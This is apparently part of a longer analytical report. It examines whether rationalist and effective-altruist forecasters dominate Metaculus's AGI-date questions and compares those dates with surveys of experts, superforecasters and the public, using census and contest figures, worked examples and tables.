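If a few dozen regular users can largely set Metaculus's AGI dates, it matters whether they come from the same circle. Metaculus recruits from the rationalist and effective-altruist communities, but there seems to be no published figure for how many of its forecasters belong to either. Any estimate of the overlap has to rely on surveys of the communities, contest entries, and weaker evidence such as who funds the site.

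### Surveys of the communities

The LessWrong census, an unofficial survey of the forum's readers, comes closest to measuring the overlap. In 2024 its organiser listed eleven communities and asked respondents whether they considered themselves members of each. For "Forecasting", 28 people answered yes, 72 answered "sorta" and 162 answered no. Metaculus wasn't on the list, and people who bet on Manifold or keep private predictions might well have answered yes without having a Metaculus account, while some who forecast on Metaculus every week may not think of that as joining a community.

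In a LessWrong census, 11% of respondents said they belonged to the forecasting community, or 38% if "sorta" answers are included. It is just as hard to say who counts as a rationalist. Although everyone in the sample had chosen to fill in the census, only 45% said they were members of LessWrong, while another 42% said "sorta". For effective altruism, 26% said they were members and 31% said "sorta". An estimate of how many Metaculus users are rationalists could therefore roughly double depending on whether it counts the "sorta" answers. Adding the rationalists to the effective altruists would also count many people twice.

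The census had only 279 respondents, and more than a quarter of them had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page. The organiser refused to believe this was true of LessWrong users in general and attributed it to who takes the survey. If people who write for the forum are also more likely to forecast, the 11% is too high for LessWrong's readers as a whole.

The following year, in *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), he also invited people who thought of themselves as "rationalist adjacent", partly because they made a good comparison group. To shorten the questionnaire, he proposed in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025) dropping the previous year's adjacent-community questions and allowing room for five questions in that section.

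Scott Alexander's surveys of his blog's readers are about twenty times larger. *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports 5,981 participants, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975. About 5,500 respondents each year agreed to let him publish their answers. But judging the AGI dates requires knowing what share of Metaculus users read his blog, and even a perfect survey of his readers could only show what share of them use Metaculus.

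### Why one share doesn't give the other

People easily confuse these two shares. Suppose a community has *R* members, a fraction *x* of them forecast on Metaculus, and Metaculus has *M* forecasters in all. The community's share of the forecasters is then

*x* × *R* / *M*.

A survey of either community estimates only the share of its members who forecast on Metaculus. The share of Metaculus forecasters who belong to that community also depends on the community's size, which is very hard to establish for a loose network of blog readers.

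If 10% of the 5,975 respondents to Alexander's 2025 survey also forecast on Metaculus, that would be about 600 people, or 4% of the 15,000 forecasters that Orr counted. But many people read a blog without filling in its surveys. If Alexander's blog has another 54,000 such readers, the share of Metaculus forecasters who read it depends almost entirely on how many of them forecast.

| Share of the silent readers who forecast on Metaculus | All readers who forecast there | Readers' share of 15,000 forecasters |
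|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 4% |
| 1% | 1,140 | 8% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 40% |

The 10% and the 54,000 are invented, so none of these rows is an estimate. They show that if 10% of survey respondents forecast on Metaculus, readers could make up anywhere from 4% to 40% of the site's forecasters. In the last row, readers are 40% of the forecasters even though 90% of readers never forecast there. That row is probably the least realistic, because people who answer a reader survey are likely to be keener on forecasting than those who don't.

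### The Astral Codex Ten contests

Alexander's yearly prediction contest is the strongest link between his readers and Metaculus. The site has followed his predictions since at least February 2022, when christian (2022) gave them their own page, *Scott Alexander's 2022 Predictions*. But people could enter the early contests without a Metaculus account, so the number of entries in those contests is a poor guide to the overlap.

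For the 2022 contest, 508 people gave Alexander and two colleagues their probabilities on 71 questions. Alexander's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) compares groups of entrants and reports his disappointment that LessWrong users didn't do significantly better than the rest. He therefore had information on which entrants used LessWrong, but they were forecasting for his own contest, and the comparison doesn't show which entrants also used Metaculus.

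The next contest came closer to measuring the overlap. Metaculus published the same fifty questions on its site, but the rules in its *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) required entrants to fill in Alexander's Google Form, which began with five demographic questions. Forecasting on Metaculus as well was "encouraged, but not sufficient". About 3,300 people entered the main round, according to Alexander's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). Some had Metaculus accounts and others presumably didn't. People who forecast only on Metaculus weren't in the contest. Alexander let entrants leave an email address or a password so that he could match their forecasts with their answers to his reader survey, but he didn't ask for a Metaculus username, which would have let him count how many entrants had one.

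For 2024, Alexander invited Metaculus to run the whole contest. *Metaculus Hosts ACX 2024 Prediction Contest*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered $2,500 in prizes, and Metaculus picked the winners from the forecasts on its site as of 21 January. From then on, all entrants were Metaculus users. The 2025 contest drew the 3,000 or more forecasters mentioned earlier, equal to at least a fifth of Orr's 15,000. This is the best evidence that Alexander's followers make up a noticeable share of the site's users.

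The contest's entrants weren't necessarily Alexander's readers, since Metaculus' regular users had every reason to enter too, and for 2026 Metaculus explicitly invited experienced forecasters along with newcomers. Nor is everyone who reads Alexander a rationalist in any stronger sense. Of the seven people who won prizes for 2022, three had never forecast before, and one of them described himself as a high-school dropout and manual labourer. Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who was among the winners for 2023, said he just follows the news. Such people might later have followed the contest onto Metaculus and gone on to forecast AGI, or they might have made fifty guesses in January and left. Metaculus could find out from its own records, but doesn't seem to have published the answer.

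Alexander's readers also influence what Metaculus users are asked. They submitted all the questions in the 2026 contest, which covered AI, politics, international affairs and culture. Astral Codex Ten listed ten prizes for the best questions, worth $3,000 in total. But readers can suggest questions without making forecasts.

### Announcements on the forums

Metaculus has also advertised to both communities for years. On LessWrong, Williams announced new tournaments, new scoring rules, multiple-choice questions and a forecasting-bot contest with $120,000 in prizes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, christian posted the user survey and invited readers to apply for jobs on a team devoted to AI forecasting.

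People who saw the posts didn't necessarily join, and the posts don't seem to have caused much excitement. After announcing at least ten projects, the LessWrong account had 356 karma, a running total of votes from other users. By comparison, a quarter of the people who reported their karma in the 2024 census had 500 or more. Karma is a crude guide, since a reader can click through to a contest without voting for the post. Sign-ups by referring website would be far better evidence.

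Some Metaculus projects were of particular interest to effective altruists. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Metaculus* lists forecasting projects with GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, and in support of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wanted forecasts about Chinese AI chips. A series on the future of AI used research questions from the consultancy Arb Research. People who came for these projects would be more likely than most to stay for the AGI questions, so even if few people joined through the forums, those few could influence the forecast AGI dates more than the site's other forecasts.

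### Money and founders

Arguments about Metaculus and effective altruism often involve Metaculus's funding, which is much easier to document than its membership. The two grants described earlier, from the effective-altruist infrastructure fund and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), total $5.8 million. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which effective altruists ran with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also paid for a set of questions about human progress over the next century.

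That project's funders helped choose its topics, but their grant didn't attract many forecasters. Metaculus chose the topics with the funders and the data website Our World in Data, and relevance to effective altruism was one of their criteria. The questions covered, for example, the number of chickens that would be slaughtered for meat in 2122 and the world's stock of nuclear warheads. Metaculus offered $20,000 in prizes for the public tournament, but the tournament's questions drew an average of 19 forecasters each, about a hundredth of the number on the harder AGI question.

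The grants don't show what the forecasters believe, just as American intelligence funding for the Good Judgment Project didn't show that its volunteers worked in intelligence. Funding can indirectly affect who takes part, because it pays for staff and contests, and a site with many questions about AI will attract people who worry about AI. No one knows how strong that effect has been.

The founders' ties are even weaker evidence of overlap. Aguirre's part in the Future of Life Institute shows that at least one of the three founders cared about the dangers of AI. That may help explain why Metaculus has asked about AGI since 2020, but it reveals very little about the users who have answered. The site's FAQ describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes, which is also weak evidence because many people with altruistic motives have never heard of effective altruism.

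### The forecasters whose names people know

Some prominent Metaculus forecasters belong to the effective-altruist movement. When Alexander wrote up the 2022 contest, Peter Wildeford was one of the top forecasters on Metaculus and co-head of Rethink Priorities, an effective-altruist research organisation. Alexander called him a superforecaster the following year, so Wildeford belongs to three of the groups that people compare when they argue about AI dates. Eli Lifland wrote in *Bottlenecks to More Impactful Crowd Forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had forecast on Metaculus at least semi-actively since March 2020 and also used two other forecasting sites.

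Adding other well-known names, such as Linch Zhang, would not make the list more representative. Effective altruists who forecast tend to discuss it on forums and podcasts, so their names are easier to recognise than those of people who forecast without publicising it. A list of recognisable names would therefore be full of effective altruists even if they were a small minority of the best forecasters.

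The winners of the 2023 contest show how much such a list can miss. The winner of the main round used the pseudonym Small Singapore and didn't answer Alexander's emails offering the prize money. The runner-up had given only the name Ian and an email address. Since even the organiser couldn't find out who won, outsiders have little hope of describing the typical anonymous account.

Two of that year's winners mentioned forecasting on Metaculus. They had entered a separate round in which people could study everyone else's guesses first. One worked in real estate in Oregon and the other was a psychologist in Israel, and neither mentioned effective altruism or LessWrong in the biography Alexander printed. They show that a strong Metaculus forecaster needn't be a professional effective altruist, but they are poor examples of forecasters with no connection to the community, because they entered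 a contest on a rationalist blog.

### Recruits from elsewhere

Metaculus has put at least as much effort into attracting people with no tie to either community. The contest it ran with the investment firm Bridgewater offered $25,000 in prizes and a possible job there. In the contest's second year, Metaculus opened it to people anywhere in the world and gave undergraduates their own leaderboard, according to a Metaculus banner above christian's page. A student who wants a career in finance might enter without having any view on AI risk.

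The Bridgewater contest's 17,000 registrations were more than five times the number of forecasters in Alexander's contest at about the same time, and nearly three times the number of respondents to his reader survey. Most of the registrants probably came from outside the rationalist community, though a few will have been rationalist undergraduates who wanted the job. Some may never have made a forecast, and Metaculus hasn't said how many did.

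Metaculus has worked with other partners too. It ran an influenza forecasting challenge to support the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In October 2025, Metaculus (2025) shared a partner's post about a US Democracy Threat Index that the two had created together, and a report from Bright Line Watch, which asks experts to rate the state of American democracy. These subjects should appeal to epidemiologists and political scientists.

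Partnerships with outside organisations don't show that many epidemiologists or political scientists joined, because an organisation can supply its name and data for a question that the site's usual forecasters answer. The mpox study gives some reason to doubt that many joined, since very few of the invited modellers seem to have taken part. The Bridgewater registrations are stronger evidence of outside recruitment because they show that individual people signed up, not only a partner organisation.

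People who came to Metaculus through finance or public health may also stick to those subjects. If so, they make the site as a whole more varied, but not the group that answers the AGI questions. The rationalist share of all accounts could therefore fall without changing who sets the AGI dates.

### How large the overlap could be

Judging very roughly from the contest figures, rationalists and effective altruists might make up between 5% and 40% of forecasters on the whole site. The share is 5% (750 of Orr's 15,000) if a quarter of the 3,000 people in Alexander's 2025 contest would call themselves rationalists or effective altruists and no other forecasters on the site would. It is 40% if all 3,000 would, along with another 3,000 who skipped the contest. Counting the Bridgewater registrants as users would more than halve both percentages, unless many of them were already in the 15,000.

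Members of the two communities are almost certainly heavily over-represented on Metaculus compared with the general public. The communities are such a tiny part of any country's population that even 5% of users would be far more than their share. There is no good evidence that they are most of the site's users, and the scale of the Bridgewater contest counts against it.

The AGI questions could look quite different, since these communities share an interest in AI. In the 2024 census, 24% of LessWrong respondents considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, which works on making advanced AI do what people intend, and another 29% said "sorta". Such people are probably more drawn to a question about AGI than an investor or an epidemiologist would be.

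A small community can dominate such a question if its members are more likely to forecast on it and update more often. Suppose 600 of a site's 15,000 forecasters, or 4%, belong to the two communities. If half of them forecast on the harder AGI question, they make up 300 of its roughly 1,900 forecasters, or 16%. Suppose also that those 300 update once a month, while the other 1,600 update once a year. In a typical month, the communities would make 300 updates and everybody else about 133. Because Metaculus gives newer forecasts so much more weight, the communities would hold roughly two thirds of the total weight under the formula from earlier in the decade.

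| Group | Members of the two communities |
|---|---|
| All forecasters on the site | 4% |
| Forecasters on the harder AGI question | 16% |
| Weight in that question's Community Prediction | about 69% |

These numbers are also invented, and the last figure would fall to 16% or below under other assumptions about who updates. If the members forecast once in 2021 and never updated, they would have almost no weight today. But nothing in the example is far-fetched, so knowing the members' share of all users wouldn't be enough to tell whether a worry about the AGI dates was justified.

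The forecasters who carry the most weight at any moment are few enough for Metaculus to survey. The newest 59 forecasts carry half the weight under the same formula, and Metaculus can look up the accounts behind them. It could email the account owners one question, whether they consider themselves part of either community, as long as "sorta" was a possible answer. Metaculus would need to repeat the survey over several months, since a big AI release can replace most of the 59 forecasts in a week.

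## How do the AI forecasts differ from those of experts, superforecasters and the public?

Metaculus hasn't surveyed the people behind its AGI dates, but their answers look very different from those of groups whose recruitment is documented. In late October 2026, the medians on its two AGI questions were September 2027 and November 2030, while experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed that spring gave a median of 2050. The groups answered different questions, some of them years apart, so who the forecasters are can explain only part of the difference.

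The 2050 figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth survey round. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024. It published the results of that latest survey in September 2026, and the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports them.

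The main source for older dates is Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), which covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. It also gives forecasts from Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters with ties to effective altruism.

| Group | Date of answers | People | What has to happen | Condition | Median |
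|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | about 1,800 accounts | AI passes four tests | none | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, easier question | late October 2026 | about 1,800 accounts | the same | none | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | about 1,900 accounts | AI passes four harder tests, including the model car | none | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, harder question | late October 2026 | about 1,900 accounts | the same | none | November 2030 |
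| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | over 300 on the panel | most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | about 60 on the panel | the same | the same | 2047 |
| LEAP public | April–May 2026 | about 1,400 on the panel | the same | the same | none published |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | science continues undisrupted (2023 wording) | 2042 |
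| Samotsvety | January 2023 | a small team | AI passes a Turing test against a very capable person | none stated | about 2042 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 32–34 | AI passes four tests, without the model car | none | 2060 |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | 23–24 | the same | none | 2046 |

The Samotsvety team gave a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Its median of around 2042 is a linear interpolation between those points.

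### How the other groups found their people

The Forecasting Research Institute invited people to join LEAP because of their standing in a field. When it described the panel in 2025, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy, who made up more than a third of the "AI experts". The superforecasters had earned that title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the public group had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute reweighted their answers to match the US population.

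AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. It received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey thought their sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

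This method has a big advantage over an open website, because AI Impacts knows whom it invited. After the 2023 survey, it checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But it could only check characteristics it had on record. If researchers who expect AGI soon are keener to answer a long questionnaire about it, a comparison by country or seniority might not reveal that.

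Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament worked on nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Only nine AI specialists answered the question about when advanced AI would arrive, and a different nine could easily have given a median other than 2046. All the participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer.

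Unlike Metaculus, each of these projects chose whom to invite, and none closely resembles the others. The LEAP experts are a mixture of professors, policy staff and industry employees, so disagreeing with them isn't the same as disagreeing with people who build AI.

### The same people answering a stricter question

The same group's forecasts can vary widely with the definition used. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median for when every occupation would be fully automatable was 2098. That 56-year gap is more than three times the gap between the LEAP experts and Metaculus.

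80,000 Hours found a similar result in the 2023 survey puzzling, because occupations are "just bundles of tasks". Respondents may have pictured jobs, such as the priesthood, that would remain human even if a machine could do them, or they may not have thought very carefully. The researchers who ran the latest survey didn't know why the gap was so large either, though they thought differences in definition and wording contributed. The 56 years may therefore not be the extra time that a stricter standard requires.

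The tournament's superforecasters also gave different answers depending on the definition. They gave a 50% chance that by 2060 a system would pass four tests much like those on Metaculus. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or change the economy as much as that would. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.8%. Transformative AI was defined as AI that brings a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

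LEAP defines AGI mainly by performance at work, rather than by tests like those Metaculus uses. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panelists must also agree that such a system exists, which might not happen until years after it does.

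An AI could meet the harder Metaculus definition and still fall short of LEAP's if it cost too much to run or couldn't manage long projects. Metaculus's definition is stricter in one respect, because it includes the model car task and LEAP's leaves out physical work. Overall, LEAP's definition is probably harder to meet, which would explain some of its later date, but nobody has measured how much by asking the same group both questions.

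A stricter definition doesn't always come with a later date when different groups are forecasting. AI Impacts' definition covers every task, including physical ones, so it looks harder to satisfy than LEAP's. Yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 2042, eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, and they answered well over a year before the LEAP experts did. Either the two groups really disagree or the format affected their answers.

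How forecasts are collected and combined could matter a good deal. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that respondents to AI Impacts' survey give several pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. The resulting year is therefore not the median of dates that respondents gave. Metaculus takes a recency-weighted median, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's forecast.

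### What LEAP's condition does to its date

LEAP's median forecast of 2050 is conditional on a majority of its panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The panelists gave the probability of this happening, and then the year they expected it if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance, so the 2050 median excludes the other 20%, in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never, or the panel doesn't agree that it has arrived.

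Metaculus includes those possibilities in its median. To put the LEAP experts on the same footing, let *F*(*t*) be the probability of AGI by year *t* given that it arrives before 2100. The overall probability by that year is then

0.8 × *F*(*t*).

This reaches 50% when *F*(*t*) is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, linear interpolation puts the overall median halfway between those dates, in 2057. The calculation is rough, because it treats the median answers to two questions as if they came from one person.

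The condition made LEAP's dates look closer to Metaculus's than they were. In March 2026, shortly before the survey, Metaculus gave September 2032 for the harder question. LEAP's published median was about 17 years later than that, and its adjusted median is about 25 years later. The superforecasters' date of 2047 would also become later if adjusted, since they too gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100.

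Applying the same condition to the Metaculus forecast would hardly change its median date. In August 2025, the forecast had only 1.4% of its probability after 2199. Even if 5% lay after 2100, excluding it would make the median only about half a year earlier.

### How quickly the dates change

AI researchers' median forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then fell quickly. Portfolio gives 2061 for the 2016 survey, 2059 for 2022, 2047 for 2023 and 2042 for December 2024. The biggest change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

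According to AI Impacts, the number of participants also rose in that interval, from about 700 to 2,778, and the number of venues rose from two to six. ChatGPT is probably the main reason for the earlier date, but the wider sample may have contributed.

Surveys continue to be cited long after respondents answer them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from early 2026, contrasted estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and computing trends with a survey median of 2047. That median came from the newest large survey then available, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which researchers had answered in October 2023. Even the 2042 figure was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it.

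If the researchers' median had kept moving earlier by five years every fourteen months, it would have reached about 2036 by the time of the LEAP survey. That is only a few years after the Metaculus date. But such an extrapolation is risky because AI dates don't always move earlier, as Metaculus's own harder question shows.

| Harder AGI question on | Median | Middle half of the probability | Accounts |
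|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | – | – |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 1,741 |
| late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | about 1,800 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | about 1,800 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | – | about 1,900 |
| late October 2026 | November 2030 | – | about 1,900 |

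Between February and late October 2025, the Metaculus median on the harder question shifted later by more than three years. The median on the easier question shifted more slowly, from May 2027 in July 2025 to April 2028 the following spring. On the harder question, the gap between the December 2024 survey and Metaculus was 12 years using the February 2025 median and nine years using the October 2025 median.

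The forecasters may have changed their minds during 2025, or different people may have been forecasting. At least 242 new accounts answered the harder question between February and August. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the newcomers would have held about 95% of the weight under the formula from earlier in the decade. Some earlier forecasters surely did update, so the newcomers' true share was lower, but there were enough of them to matter.

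The latest change was even faster, as the harder question's median moved 23 months earlier and the easier one's 11 months earlier between July and late October 2026. OpenAI released its Astra model in September. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the company's president hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. LEAP's panelists answered before that release, while Metaculus forecasters could update afterwards, so comparing LEAP with the October medians exaggerates how much the two groups disagree.

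### Forecasts from the same day in 2022

The tournament offers the closest comparison, because Hadshar recorded the Metaculus medians on 31 October 2022, the day the tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts. The medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. The experts gave 2046, and the superforecasters gave 2060, with a 90% confidence interval of 2035 to 2120.

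In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus forecasters already expected AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did. People often discount the superforecasters' date because it predates ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to compare it with Metaculus forecasts today, but it doesn't explain the gap in October 2022.

The difference in definition does not easily explain the gap either. Hadshar judged the tournament's criteria to be stricter than those of the easier Metaculus question and weaker than those of the harder one. If the Metaculus crowd had answered the tournament question consistently, its median should have fallen between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' median was 20 to 32 years later than that, and the experts' was 6 to 18 years later.

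80,000 Hours made a less closely matched comparison. It listed the year by which each group gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving, ranging from 2026 for AI company leaders to 2047 for the tournament's superforecasters, with Metaculus at 2027. The Metaculus and company figures were from January 2025, more than two years after the tournament. 80,000 Hours also treated Samotsvety's forecast as using the Metaculus definition, but Samotsvety had forecast when an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% who could consult experts.

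The 2022 comparison has weaknesses too. The tournament's participants spent months arguing about their answers, whereas Metaculus users did nothing similar. Over those months, the superforecasters' dates became 38% less spread out and the AI specialists' dates became 35% more spread out. If people who discuss AGI for months tend to end up with later dates, part of the 20-year gap comes from the tournament's procedure.

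The participants' answers also depended on how the question was asked. In the survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain such a difference. The estimate of at least 20 years assumes that the Metaculus crowd would have answered more consistently.

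### How much the choice of people can explain

The comparisons below differ in how much they hold constant.

| Comparison | What stays about the same | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | date, and roughly the definition | Metaculus at least 20 years earlier |
| Metaculus and tournament experts, October 2022 | date, and roughly the definition | Metaculus at least 6 years earlier |
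| Metaculus (harder question) and AI Impacts' researchers, winter 2024–25 | date | Metaculus 12 years earlier |
| Metaculus (harder question) and LEAP experts, spring 2026 | date | Metaculus 17 years earlier, or about 25 after the adjustment |
| LEAP superforecasters and LEAP experts, spring 2026 | date, definition and condition | superforecasters 3 years earlier |
| AI Impacts' researchers on tasks and on occupations, December 2024 | date and population | 56 years |

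Metaculus forecasters gave the earlier date in all four comparisons that include them. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one would expect it if the site attracted people unusually interested in AI. But the groups answered nearly the same question only in the 2022 comparisons. Those comparisons suggest that differences in who was asked, and in how the organisers questioned them, together put Metaculus forecasts 20 years or more ahead of superforecasters' and perhaps 10 years ahead of experts'.

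Superforecasters differ too much among themselves for the label alone to explain the gap. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a date 14 years later than its experts did, but in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave one three years earlier than its experts. Samotsvety's members also had excellent records, and in January 2023 their dates were much closer to Metaculus's than to the tournament superforecasters'. 80,000 Hours thought Samotsvety was more selected for believing that AI is "a big deal". But Samotsvety had also seen ChatGPT by then, and had given later dates in 2022, so that selection isn't the only possible explanation.

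Experts' occupations seem to have little effect on their AI forecasts. In LEAP's first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts still disagreed widely. When asked whether AI would substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

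If the same holds on Metaculus, the AGI dates wouldn't depend much on whether software engineers or economists were answering. But they could be affected if the people in each profession who join Metaculus already expect faster progress than their colleagues do. A survey that recorded only occupations wouldn't show this.

AI researchers don't always give later dates than Metaculus. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026 and defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected it around 2029, between the two Metaculus medians.

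The survey is small, and its participants plainly understood "AGI" in different ways. More than half thought it would require a scientific breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, but nearly half thought it already existed or was at most two years away. Even so, the result weakens the case that AI researchers expect AGI in 2042 or 2050 and that Metaculus is an outlier.

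Manifold's copy of the harder Metaculus question uses exactly the same terms, which is ideal for comparing the two crowds. At one point it gave an expected year of 2036, but the market had attracted only 23 traders. Its figure is also an average, which a few very late possibilities can make years later, whereas Metaculus reports a median.

### Where the public differs

The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't published an AGI median for LEAP's public group, so we can't compare the group directly with Metaculus. The nearest substitute is the LEAP panelists' forecast of when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, on a benchmark from the research organisation METR. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

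The groups agreed much more closely about the near future. Their median forecasts for the length of task AI would be able to complete with the same reliability by the end of 2026 were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The public therefore expected almost the same progress as the other groups over the next eight months but much slower progress after that.

The public also expected AI to have a smaller effect on society than experts and superforecasters did. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where electricity is an 8, experts expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040 on average, superforecasters 7.89 and the public 7.25. In LEAP's earlier waves, the public forecast less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions.

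Metaculus forecasters expect AGI sooner than the LEAP experts do, and those experts expect faster progress than the public does, so Metaculus's dates are very probably earlier than the public's would be, though the size of the gap is unknown. LEAP's public sample also consists largely of people who had been unusually engaged in earlier research, and people who ignore such studies may have thought less about the future of AI.

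### Early dates without high estimates of catastrophe

In 2022, Samotsvety published a 25% estimate of AI risk, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the Metaculus estimate was only 2–2.5%. This suggests that the Metaculus crowd didn't simply share effective altruism's concern about AI. If it had, it should also have given a high probability of an AI catastrophe, not only early dates.

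The two numbers describe different events. Samotsvety estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. The same discussion links to Metaculus's Ragnarök series, which covers disasters that kill at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. An AI takeover that killed few people would count only for Samotsvety. The Metaculus series would include an AI-assisted war that killed a billion people but left humans in charge, which Samotsvety's estimate excludes.

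The 2022 tournament allows a fairer comparison because it used the same threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the AI specialists put it at 12%. The organisers listed a Metaculus figure of 3.99% beside these. Metaculus was much closer to the superforecasters on catastrophe, although its AGI dates were closer to the experts'.

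In a footnote to its post, Samotsvety recommended giving Metaculus's views on AI little weight, partly because the site rewarded shallow forecasts on many questions. Samotsvety guessed that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI. Scoring may also be a problem. Another commenter mentioned the joke that nobody loses points for wrongly predicting that the world won't end. This gives forecasters who care about points a reason to put a low probability on extinction, though the reason is weaker for a disaster that 90% of people survive.

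The estimates still depend heavily on the group and the wording. LEAP's panelists forecast the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In 2026 the median expert put it at 5% by 2100 and the median superforecaster at 2.4%, Insider.gr reports. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median of 10% in December 2024, but their question covered human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the wording Portfolio reports doesn't include a 2100 deadline.

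Selection can affect estimates of catastrophic risk far more than forecasts of dates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together because they disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Metaculus's median would be hard to explain if most of the people who answered its catastrophe questions had come from the concerned side. But they might not have been the same people who answered the AGI questions, and Metaculus hasn't published how much the two groups overlapped.

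## Do the AI numbers reflect independent judgement or a shared outlook?

About 1,900 accounts have forecast on Metaculus's harder AGI question. Combining their forecasts should give a very reliable date if the forecasters go wrong for unrelated reasons, but it hardly helps if they all make the same mistake.

### How much a shared mistake costs

The variance of the average, given earlier, is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), where each error has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. The sum of *n* errors has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ², because each error contributes σ² and each ordered pair of forecasters contributes ρσ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*². With 1,900 forecasters there are about 3.6 million ordered pairs, so even a small correlation adds more to the variance than the individual errors do.

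Suppose each person's error has a standard deviation of ten years. The table gives the standard deviation of the average's error.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,900 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 1.0 years | 0.2 years |
| 0.1 | 4.4 years | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.5 | 7.4 years | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |

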